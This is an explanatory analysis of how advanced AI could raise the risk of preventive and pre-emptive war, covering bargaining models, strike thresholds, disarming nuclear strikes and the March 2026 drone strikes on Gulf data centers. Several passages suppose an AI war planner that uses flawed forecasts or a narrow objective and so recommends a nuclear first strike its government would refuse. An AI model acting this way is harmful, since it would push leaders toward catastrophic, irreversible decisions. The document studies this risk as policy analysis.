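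Patell and Guest admit that these mechanisms are speculative and far outside normal policy. More modest steps are available now, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, or giving Congress more say over first strikes. Patell and Guest think several weak measures together might reassure a rival when one alone would not. In the two-period example, restraint prevents war if it guarantees A at least 0.4 of tomorrow's prize, instead of the 0.1 that B would otherwise leave it. A great power might value a promise of bare survival at less than 0.4, so even a believable promise could fail to prevent war if it guaranteed too little.

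### How a rival's uncertainty helps

Reassurance is hardest when the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it ruthlessly. Patell and Guest consider such certainty unrealistic. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is close to getting it, or that it would use the advantage to destroy other states. If so, much less of the reassurance has to come from restraint.

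In their model, war harms the rival by c, and domination by the United States harms it by a larger amount, V. The rival should attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is above c/V. If domination is ten times as bad as war, that threshold is 10 percent. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, the United States has to persuade it that the chance of misuse is below 10 percent. But if the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, the chance of domination is a quarter of the chance of misuse. The United States then only has to persuade the rival that the chance of misuse is below 40 percent.

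The promise may not have to last forever either, since a rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does. Uncertainty about whether a decisive advantage is possible favors peace, but uncertainty about who would win a war today can make both sides overconfident.

### How large and how fast the advantage would be

Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is, and Patell and Guest place *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* near the low end of the range. Much of the disagreement is about how far and how fast p2 would fall. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI improves explosively. In those months, the leader could move from roughly human-level systems to far better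 ones.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks the advantage would be real but much smaller. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would often lose. Germany's plan for conquering France in 1940 was brilliant, but if the Allies had understood it sooner, they might have surrounded the attacking army. Even the best plan a machine could have found would still have been a gamble. New military AI might also have blind spots that an enemy could exploit.

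Weisiger is also skeptical about the advantage of speed. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple nets. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. An army that relied on AI would therefore have to replace equipment constantly, and factory output would limit what it could do. Weisiger expects AI to outperform people most clearly in cyberattack, but some critical systems have no connection to outside networks. Even complete battlefield victory may not bring political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

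Other work supports parts of this case. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which takes the dangers of a race very seriously, accepts that even if a superintelligence designed a missile shield, ordinary industry might still need time to build it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that very advanced AI might overwhelm a state with today's systems but not one that was only slightly behind. It cites research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that armed forces are unlikely to gain dominance from AI quickly. Rendall and colleagues add that espionage might make any lead short-lived.

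The argument about close followers is the most persuasive of these, because it doesn't depend on AI being weak. The argument about factories is less secure, since AI might also speed up production. *The Manhattan Trap* agrees that gradual gains would probably spread to other countries before anyone pulled far ahead, but it also warns that a slow rise would give rivals plenty of notice and time to intervene. Bargaining theory suggests that rivals could use the same time to negotiate, and that smaller steps would give them less reason to fight.

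If Weisiger is right, p2 might fall from 0.8 to only 0.65 instead of 0.3, and a state that understood this would wait. Weisiger grants that AI could still be destabilizing if leaders believed the stronger claims about it. An AI planner could make the same error if it used its owners' forecast. If that forecast put p2 at 0.3 when the true value was 0.65, the planner would recommend a war worth 1.40 to its state, when waiting could have brought as much as 1.45.

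## The gain from striking first

A surprise attack can weaken a state in an hour, while a rival's rise usually takes years to do so. The attacker can destroy aircraft on the ground and cut communications before the victim can respond. Two states can therefore have reason to attack each other even if they are equally strong and expect to remain so.

Fearon compares two states that would each gain from striking first to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than face him in a gunfight. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger killed by the first shot cannot punish the shooter.

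### When no settlement can hold

The bargaining model has so far given A the same chance of winning whoever moves first. Now let pf be A's chance if it attacks first and ps its chance if B does. The difference, pf − ps, is the first-strike advantage. A will keep to a settlement only if its share x is worth at least as much as a surprise attack, which is pf − cA. B wins with probability 1 − ps if it strikes first, so it will keep to the settlement only if 1 − x is at least 1 − ps − cB. A settlement that both sides will keep must therefore satisfy

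pf − cA ≤ x ≤ ps + cB

No share can do so if

pf − ps > cA + cB

In the running example each side's cost is 0.15, so the range disappears once the first-strike advantage is above 0.30.

| A's chance if it strikes first (pf) | A's chance if B does (ps) | Advantage | A needs at least | B will leave A at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
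| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

In the last row, if A holds 0.60 of the prize and B holds 0.40, A could get 0.65 by a surprise attack, and B could get 0.45 by one. If both attack at once, neither has surprise, and they get the 0.45 and 0.25 of an ordinary war. Both would rather have kept the peace, but this is another commitment problem, which Powell traces to the same cause as preventive war, a large and rapid shift of power. If A waits and B strikes, A's chance of winning falls from 0.80 to 0.40 in a single move.

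A weapon can favor the offense in several senses, but Fearon shows that the commitment problem arises only when attacking improves a state's odds of winning. A weapon that merely makes attacks cheaper narrows the bargaining range without creating this problem. One that makes total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, can even widen the range, because states that care most about survival will fear war more. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack, and find that the states' welfare first falls and then rises as the advantage of the offense grows. Showing that AI makes peace impossible would therefore require showing that it makes going first much better than going second, not just that it leads to cheap drones or more decisive battles.

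### How likely an attack has to be

When the range disappears, at least one side does better by attacking, even if it is certain the other would stay at peace. More often, a planner prefers peace but is not sure that the enemy does. Its choice then depends on q, the probability that the enemy will attack, and on four payoffs.

| | B stays at peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | R | S |
| A attacks | F | M |

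Waiting gives A an expected payoff of (1 − q)R + qS, and striking gives it (1 − q)F + qM. Striking is better when q(M − S) is larger than (1 − q)(R − F), or

q > (R − F) / ((R − F) + (M − S))

The right-hand side is the strike threshold, the probability of enemy attack above which a planner does better by attacking first. R − F is the loss from attacking an enemy that would have stayed at peace, and M − S is the loss from waiting when the enemy would attack. The formula assumes both are positive.

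If A holds 0.60 of the prize, with pf at 0.70 and ps at 0.50, as in the second row of the earlier table, then R is 0.60, F is 0.55, M is 0.45 and S is 0.35. The threshold is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10), or one-third. A settlement still exists, but A should abandon it if it thinks the probability that B will attack is above one-third. Without a first-strike advantage, the threshold would be 100 percent.

The threshold falls further as the first blow becomes more harmful. Only S changes in the next table. A negative value means A ends up worse off than if it had given up the whole prize without a fight.

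| A's payoff if B strikes first (S) | Cost of waiting wrongly (M − S) | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 20% |
| −0.05 | 0.50 | 9% |
| −0.50 | 0.95 | 5% |
| −4.50 | 4.95 | 1% |

In the bottom row of the table, A should start a war that is 99 percent likely to be unnecessary. But that holds only if attacking would spare A the harm. Suppose B has a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate with unacceptable damage. F might then be −4.00 and M −4.40, with S still at −4.50. The threshold rises to 98 percent, even though B's first strike is as dangerous as before. A's incentive to strike first therefore depends heavily on whether AI can find and destroy nuclear forces.

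### Critical risk and first-strike stability

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to the nuclear standoff in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), where he called the threshold the "critical risk". His calculation is slightly simpler because it assumes that an attacker gets the same result whether or not the enemy was about to attack. M then equals F, and the formula becomes (R − F)/(R − S). In the first row of the table above, this lowers the threshold from 33 percent to 20. The simplification makes striking look better than it is, since it assumes that surprise works even against an enemy whose own attack is under way.

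Ellsberg used the idea to criticize a plan to put unprotected, fixed missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could have destroyed these missiles in a surprise attack, so they would hardly have reduced what it stood to gain by striking first. But they would have made an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union, which would have lowered the Soviet critical risk. The American critical risk would also have fallen, because the United States would have had more to gain from attacking. Ellsberg warned that with a low enough critical risk, a strike could look rational even on the kind of ambiguous signal that any warning system produces from time to time. Submarines and mobile missiles raise critical risks, provided they add little to their owner's ability to strike first.

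Later RAND analysts tried to measure the problem for whole arsenals. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) say that first-strike stability exists if neither superpower sees the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis. They compared the cost of striking first with the cost of waiting and risking an enemy strike. In a 1989 RAND report, Kent and Thaler turned this comparison into an index. The analyst divides each side's cost of going first by its cost of going second, then multiplies the two ratios. A value near 1 means that neither side gains much by going first. If going first costs each side 45 and going second costs it 50, both ratios are 0.9 and the index is 0.81. If both could cut the cost of going first to 20, the index would drop to 0.16.

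The index measures the temptation to strike first that the weapons create in a crisis. It does not measure the probability of war, because it leaves out how much each side values peace and how likely each thinks an attack is. An AI planner would therefore be misreading the index if it used it as a forecast, though the index is more useful for comparing forces. Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the arsenals of their day, but warned that cutting the number of weapons could reduce stability, since their type and basing mattered more. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, extended the method to missile defenses, which can affect stability because a defense that could not stop a full attack might still stop the weakened retaliation after a first strike. They found that both superpowers could have enough defense to stop an accidental launch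 or an attack by a third country without undermining stability, but that the first phase of the planned American system seemed to exceed that level.

### Reciprocal fear

So far q has been a fixed number, but A's estimate of it depends partly on what B thinks A will do. In a paper for RAND, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asks whether a small initial chance of attack can grow because each side fears the other's fear. Schelling (1980) discusses the problem more fully, using the example of an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. Each may shoot only because he thinks the other is about to, and he may think so only because he knows the other is thinking the same about him.

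Schelling's first result is reassuring. Suppose that A and B both have a strike threshold of one-third, and that each has a 10 percent chance of attacking by accident, which both of them know. Neither has reason to strike, and each can see that the other has none, so the fear stops there. If B's chance of an accidental attack is 40 percent, A should strike at once, and B, foreseeing this, will strike too. Between players who calculate correctly from the same known risks, fear either has no effect on the decision or leads straight to war. (The initial risk could also be a suspicion that the other side is irrational.)

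Fear can grow by degrees if the players are nervous instead of calculating, and Schelling found that warning systems can have a similar effect. Such a system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and for a given amount of money, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A side that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly accept weaker evidence of one. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side reason to lower its own standard of evidence.

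Whether this settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. If each raises its own chance of a mistaken attack by half a percentage point for every point added to the other's, an initial one-point rise on A's side grows to about 1.3 points for A and 0.7 for B. If each reacts by 0.9 of a point, the same rise grows to about 5.3 points for A and 4.7 for B. If each reacts by a full point or more, both chances keep rising until there is a war or a change of policy.

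Fearon doubts that rational states would get caught in this. If both governments preferred peace and each feared only that the other would attack out of fear, he thinks it farfetched that they could not resolve the problem by talking. He also cites an earlier article by Powell which denies that the dynamic exists between rational adversaries. The objection seems a good answer to the burglar story but a weaker one to the warning system, where the danger comes from errors that neither side intends and that talking does not prevent.

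### What faster planning changes

Automated planning affects this mainly through time. Suppose the chance of an attack tonight is 1 percent, based on intelligence. A warning system detects 95 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of quiet nights. After an alarm, the probability of an attack is 16 percent. A planner with a threshold of 33 percent should wait, but one with a threshold of 9 percent should strike, even though about five alarms in six are false.

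If a second, independent check of the same quality finds nothing, the probability of attack falls back to 1 percent. This check would clear 95 percent of the false alarms. A planner that has to decide before the check is finished loses that protection, even if its reasoning is sound. Political tension also weakens the case for restraint. If the chance of attack was already 10 percent before the alarm, one alarm raises it to 68 percent, and even the more patient planner should strike.

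AI could ease this problem by analyzing sensor data faster, fitting several checks of a warning into the minutes that people now spend on one. But the benefit disappears if the enemy uses AI to prepare and launch its attack that much faster. It also disappears if the checks rely on the same model or the same data, since they will then tend to repeat the same mistake. And a commander who has a complete plan of attack within seconds may feel pressed to use it before anyone has finished checking the warning. There is little public evidence on which of these effects is larger.

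Both sides would benefit from an agreement to require stronger evidence of an attack before striking, but Schelling saw that it would be hard to verify, because inspectors who can count radars cannot observe how long a government will wait to be sure. In an AI planner, that standard of evidence may be a number in a file, which its owner can change quickly and has strong reasons to keep secret. Schelling proposed instead that states improve their warning systems, with the richer side perhaps paying for the other's, or give up some of their ability to achieve surprise. Defense ministries are unlikely to find it natural to help an enemy see better, but doing so makes a state safer because the enemy is less likely to mistake a false alarm for an attack.

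Automatic retaliation is a more complicated case. War on the Rocks describes the debate over Perimetr, the Soviet-era "Dead Hand" system for launching retaliatory strikes. Supporters of automation can argue that certain retaliation lowers the enemy's F and raises its threshold. But the same system could respond to an attack that never happened. An enemy that worries about this will raise its q, which may cancel the benefit.

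### The historical record

In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter concluded that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. According to Carnegie Council's summary of the study, he counted only three: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. If surprise were as tempting as the theory allows, such wars would be common.

The much higher figure in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) is compatible with this. Lindley examined 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 and classed 19 to 33 percent of them as pre-emptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 percent. But he counted any attack by a satisfied state on a dissatisfied one, and the data do not show how soon the attacker expected trouble, so most of these wars could have been preventive. Fearon judges preventive motives to have been more common and more important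 than pre-emptive ones.

Even 1914, the standard example, only partly fits the theory. European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but as Fearon points out, they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. They did not worry about the advantage of striking first until late in the crisis, and even then they weighed it against the political disadvantages of being the aggressor. Fearon concludes that first-strike advantages usually narrow the bargaining range without closing it, which makes other causes of war more dangerous. In 1914 the range was so narrow that a few moves meant as signals were enough to commit both sides.

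Lindley's work also suggests that attackers tend to overrate their chances. States that started wars won 73 percent of them in the nineteenth century but only 33 percent after 1945. If pf has often been lower than attackers believed, the true first-strike advantage has often been smaller too. An AI planner might estimate this advantage more accurately than a general staff, unless it relies on that staff's estimates.

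Reiter (2025) argues in *Untied Hands* that crises almost never become inadvertent wars because states prefer to keep the freedom to back down. The record of these crises is strong evidence about governments run by people with time to hesitate. It would be a poorer guide to the behavior of a state that lets a machine attack on warning, because that state gives up some of its freedom to back down.

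The political damage from aggression is also easy to leave out of a planner's objective. In the example with a threshold of 33 percent, suppose that attacking a peaceful enemy would reduce A's payoff by a further 0.10 through lost allies and sanctions, but that A would avoid this loss if the enemy was attacking anyway. The true value of F is then 0.45, which raises the threshold to 60 percent. A planner scored only on the military result would still use 33 percent, so if it thought the chance of an enemy attack was 50 percent, it would recommend a strike that its government had good reason to refuse.

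## Whether AI could make a disarming first strike possible

The threat of retaliation is the main deterrent to a first strike between nuclear powers. In the earlier example, giving B a secure second strike raised A's strike threshold from 1 percent to 98 percent, because B's surviving forces could do nearly as much harm in reply as they could have done by attacking first. If AI let one side destroy or block the other's retaliatory forces, the threshold would fall again and the advantage of going first could be decisive. Strategists call such an attack a disarming or "splendid" first strike. They disagree about whether AI could make one possible and about how much risk an attacker would accept.

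### What it would take

The attacker would first have to find the hidden forces, mainly missile submarines at sea and launchers that travel by road. It would then have to destroy them at almost the same moment as the silos and bombers, since the victim could fire whatever was left. Many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, before the first warhead lands, so the attacker would have only minutes. Cutting the links between the victim's leaders and their forces could slow retaliation, and missile defenses could stop some of it. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that these tasks partly substitute for one another, so a state with better defenses can succeed with a less thorough strike.

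AI's most plausible use in a disarming first strike may be cutting command links, according to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), an interview with two Carnegie Endowment scholars recorded in November 2025. They think a cyberattack might only delay retaliation, though the delay could give the attacker time to finish destroying the launchers and submarines. But states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines, for example, carry a "letter of last resort" with the prime minister's instructions.

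### The odds of destroying everything

If B has 100 weapons and A's attack has an independent 0.99 probability of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. On average one weapon survives, and there is a 26 percent chance that two or more do.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
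| 0.95 | 0.6% | 5 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 1 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 0.01 |

Missile defense moves the attacker to a lower row of the table by reducing the chance that any given weapon gets through. If interceptors stop nine out of ten of the weapons that survive a first strike, that chance falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation rises from 37 percent to 90 percent.

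In practice the outcomes would probably not be independent. Suppose the 100 weapons are on ten submarines, each carrying ten, and A destroys each submarine with probability 0.99. The chance of complete success is 90 percent, but every submarine that escapes leaves B with ten weapons. A flaw in the software that locates all the targets would make the outcomes even more correlated. In the extreme case, the attack destroys everything 99 percent of the time and nothing the rest of the time.

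Dependence can also work against the attacker. An early hit may warn the other forces, and an attacker with too few sensors must neglect some targets to track others. In the extreme case, exactly one weapon always survives, so the chance of complete success is zero. In all of these cases, one weapon survives on average, because each of the 100 has a 1 percent chance of surviving. With only the attack's reliability against a single weapon, a planner therefore cannot determine whether the chance of complete success is nearer to zero or to 99 percent.

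### The case that a large lead could do it

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the cost of countering nuclear forces has protected them more than physical limits have. Watching the oceans continuously and shooting down the missiles that survived a first strike would take more satellites, underwater drones and interceptors than any state has been able to afford. By the mid-2030s, AI that did most of the engineering could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, but only for the state that had it.

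The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of neutralizing an additional weapon with the cost of building it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so a state that relies on defense will go broke first. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for a missile, the rival could no longer preserve its deterrent by building more missiles.

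Pimpale cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, as evidence that prices could fall this far. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 percent on sales and administration, most of which is desk work. Components are expensive for similar reasons. A star tracker, the sensor used to determine which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

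These figures support a smaller saving than the argument needs. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the two companies would still have 31 to 51 percent of their present costs, a two- to threefold reduction. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent, which might happen if the price of components is mostly engineering too. But that would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Reversing the ratio, as in the example, would take a hundredfold reduction. A much richer state might accept equal prices, but its rival could then add decoys, which are cheaper than interceptors.

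Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* treats a surprise attack in peacetime as the most feasible kind, because most of the victim's weapons are then at known bases and only a few submarines are hard to find. Even so, the attacker would need far better missile defense than exists today. The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target, and Pimpale envisions around 100,000 in orbit. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to prepare, and that only the United States and China could attempt it. More accurate missiles could also use smaller warheads, which might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Pimpale expects this to make political leaders more willing to consider an attack. It would also make an AI planner more likely to favor one if its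 objective counted those deaths.

AI could also speed up the science behind the hardware. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one deployed, the science would already be fifty years ahead of where planners expected it to be when that submarine retired. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely on submarines being hard to detect.

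Pruet and colleagues offer the example as an illustration and don't predict whether or when it will happen. They mention research on superconductors, which could make very sensitive detectors of a submarine's metal hull, but they knew of no confirmed breakthrough from AI. They also found few measurements of how much AI accelerates science. Even a century of progress in sensing would not necessarily make the oceans transparent, since navies could use the same science to make submarines quieter and decoys more convincing.

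### Why hidden forces are hard to find

Fearon takes the opposite view in his chapter of the 2025 Perry World House volume on the AGI race. He thinks asking what even a superintelligence could not do is more useful than imagining what it might do. For example, it could not predict the choice of a general who picks a plan by tossing a coin in private. Missiles that change course at random would pose the same problem for a defense. The target of a first strike could also turn to weapons that missile defenses do not cover. Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American defenses. Fearon also reports a colleague's suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent, the great powers could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

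Randomness protects a force better against prediction than against observation, because an attacker that can see a launcher all the time does not need to guess where it will go next. Edward Geist of RAND considers whether an attacker could see everything at once in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of the book, summarizes its two main reasons for doubting that one could.

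The first reason is that sensor data can be wrong, and the enemy will try to make it wrong. An analyst needs a theory of which reports to distrust, and more reports of the same doubtful quality do not provide one. The second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Many arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same sensor readings. More readings rule out some arrangements but add to the work of checking which remain. That work can grow faster than any increase in computing power, so the answer may come too late to be useful, after the launchers have moved.

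Lin notes that the result about computation applies to the worst cases, which a commander may never face, and that an approximate answer can take far less work than an exact one. Both qualifications help an ordinary army more than they help a state planning a disarming strike. An army can do well by finding most of the enemy's tanks, but a single missile submarine that an attacker misses may carry as many as 200 warheads. The enemy also chooses how to hide, so it can try to make the problem as hard as possible. Still, the argument is about searching, so it applies much less to weapons that are at known bases when a surprise attack begins.

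Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine", which would make deception more effective instead of giving either side a perfect view. Lin notes that the defender has another advantage because it knows its own equipment and can test decoys against simulated attacks, while the attacker has to plan without knowing what the defender has done. Some of the defender's measures are very simple, such as putting netting over roads or driving the launchers faster.

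Searching for submarines at sea means covering tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided. But some navies' submarines have been much harder to find than others'. In the 80,000 Hours interview transcript, Winter-Levy says that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

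### Whether rivals could adapt in time

Much of the factual disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy compares how long the leader would need to turn an AI lead into a military advantage with how long a threatened rival would need to respond. If the rival needs longer, it is vulnerable until it catches up. Pimpale expects the leader to stay ahead because it could answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could devise the next one. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect testing, doctrine and bureaucracy to slow the leader down, even if the AI improves very quickly.

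Each view seems right about a different kind of capability. A constellation of 100,000 interceptors would take years to launch in plain view, so a rival would have time to respond. Better software for analyzing existing satellite images could enter service in secret. A dangerous gap therefore seems likelier to come from software applied to sensors already in place, though such software would do little to stop the missiles that survived. How quickly the rival can respond also depends on the measure, since it can order netting and decoys this year but may wait decades for a new class of submarine.

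Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds reasonable arguments on both sides and too little evidence to settle the question. He notes that an attacker who locates a mobile launcher must still get that information to a weapon, and the weapon must arrive before the launcher drives away. Watching the oceans would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI. But he accepts that the danger would be greater if these technologies advanced faster than most experts assume.

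Experts have underestimated AI before. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected it to take about 45 years for an algorithm to do mathematical research, but it took less than ten. This is a good reason to distrust long forecasts for software, though a weaker reason to expect that submarines will soon be easy to detect. Unlike mathematics, submarine detection requires factories and sea trials, and Pimpale also recognizes in the longer assessment that AI stops speeding up a project once people cannot run the experiments any faster.

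Pimpale expects threatened states to build more weapons and rely more on launching on warning. Horowitz thinks that states with little confidence in their second strike, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan, would be more tempted to automate parts of their nuclear forces. These responses could make retaliation more certain, but they could also make a mistaken launch more likely. Improvements in an attacker's capability could therefore raise the risk of war even if a disarming strike remained impossible.

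### A plan that nobody can test

No state can rehearse destroying another's whole arsenal, though it can test missiles and practice following its own submarines. Fearon doubts that AI could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps all have to go right and the first real trial is the war itself. Winter-Levy and Lalwani make the same point about cyberattacks, since testing one on a rival's nuclear command network could start a war.

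Simulation only partly fills the gap. Suppose A calculates from its models that it would destroy each of B's 100 weapons with probability 0.999, and so has a 90 percent chance of destroying them all. If there is also a 20 percent chance that B has a countermeasure that the models leave out and that would save at least one weapon, the true chance of complete success is 72 percent. More computing power can raise the 90 percent but does little to reduce the 20 percent, which depends on what B has concealed.

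This is the most convincing part of the case against a disarming strike, since it holds even if AI becomes extremely capable. It gives an attacker good reason to doubt that a strike would work, but the strike might still succeed. That doubt therefore protects the victim only if the attacker insists on being sure of success.

### How much risk an attacker would accept

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that leaders would insist on near certainty that a first strike would destroy the whole arsenal. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would still leave enough to do enormous damage to the United States. If a president were told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, they doubt that he would believe it firmly enough to fire hundreds of missiles. Fearon also considers a premeditated attempt unlikely. He worries more about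 an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

History gives this some support. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. According to Pimpale's longer assessment, a secret 1983 study found that a new American missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos on generous assumptions, at a time when the navy could track almost all Soviet missile submarines. The United States did not attack then either. These cases involve only one country, though, and its leaders never believed that a rival was about to gain permanent control over them.

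Pimpale treats the acceptable level of retaliation as variable. Some governments might tolerate the loss of a city or two, particularly if they were authoritarian or already at war. Two analysts could therefore agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about whether a state would attack.

An AI planner that maximizes expected value might accept odds that leaders have refused. Suppose A holds 0.60 of the prize in peacetime, and a disarming strike would win it the whole prize but bring losses of 0.10, not counting retaliation. Each surviving weapon would destroy one of A's cities, which the planner counts as a loss of 0.20. If A destroys each of B's 100 weapons with probability 0.99, it loses one city on average, and the strike is worth 1 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.70. The planner recommends the strike because 0.70 is more than 0.60, even though A has a 63 percent chance of losing at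 least one city.

If the planner's objective counted the loss of a city as 0.50 of the prize, it would wait, because the strike would be worth only 0.40, less than A's peacetime share of 0.60. But maximizing expected value sets no fixed limit on the risk a planner will take, though it is not reckless in itself. If the prize became three times as valuable and everything else stayed the same, A's peacetime share would still be 0.60 of the prize, but the loss of a city would fall to about 0.17. The strike would then be worth about 0.80, and the planner would recommend it.

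The average can also hide the worst outcome. If a single flaw could make the whole attack fail, A has a 99 percent chance of losing nothing and a 1 percent chance of losing 100 cities. A still loses one city on average, so the planner scores this strike the same as before. Few leaders would consider the two gambles equal, but the planner will treat them differently only if its objective counts the destruction of the country as more than 100 times as bad as the loss of one city.

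## Vulnerable AI infrastructure and the pressure to use it before losing it

A state that depends on AI to plan its wars gives its enemies new targets. Large data centers are easier to find than missile submarines because they stay in one place and draw a conspicuous amount of power. Strategists use the term "use-it-or-lose-it pressure" for the incentive to use a capability now because it may be destroyed later. Fear that a rival will disable its AI first is enough to put a state under this pressure, even if the state has no hope of disarming the rival and is not in long-term decline.

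### What an AI planner runs on

An AI war planner needs its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), computers to run them, power and cooling, and network links that bring in intelligence and carry out orders. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of the Perry World House volume, lists further targets in a country's wider AI industry, including chip factories, laboratories and researchers. An attacker could use missiles, hacking, sabotage or assassination.

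These parts differ greatly in how long a state would need to replace them. The times below are only rough.

| Part | How concentrated | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | One set of files, easy to copy | Hours if a copy exists elsewhere, months of retraining if not |
| Computers that run the planner | One site or many, as the owner chooses | Hours to move the work to spare machines, months or years to rebuild a site |
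| Power and cooling | Often one system for a whole site | Hours to switch to a backup, months or years for major equipment |
| Network links | A few cables may carry most of the traffic | Hours to reroute, weeks to repair a cable at sea |
| Advanced chips | A few factories worldwide | Years to build a new factory |

The weights are the easiest part to protect. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A state can keep copies in a dozen places, though each copy gives spies another chance to steal the weights. One copy of the model can run on a single rack of specialized chips, but a planner that simulates thousands of campaigns at once needs far more chips.

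A project to build the next model is much harder to protect than a finished planner. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the most advanced training needs data centers so large and hot that a state could not easily put them underground. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But a state that lost its training sites could still fight with the models it had.

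### The strikes on Gulf data centers

The war between the United States and Iran gave the first direct evidence of how well commercial data centers withstand attack. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that this knocked out two of the three availability zones in the Emirates. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power and connections, so a failure in one should not bring down the others. Kahn (2026) reports that the outages disrupted banking and payments. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and gave Amazon's support for the US military as the reason. It is not publicly known whether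 any military planning system went down.

Recovery took far longer than AWS first expected. At one site in the Emirates, the fire department shut off both the main power supply and the backup generators while it fought the blaze. In an early notice quoted by 404 Media, AWS expected restoring connections to take several hours. But the strikes turned out to have caused structural damage, and water from the firefighting caused further damage (Fortune, 2026). Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region a second time later in March, according to The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. By April 30, recovery was expected to take several more months, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

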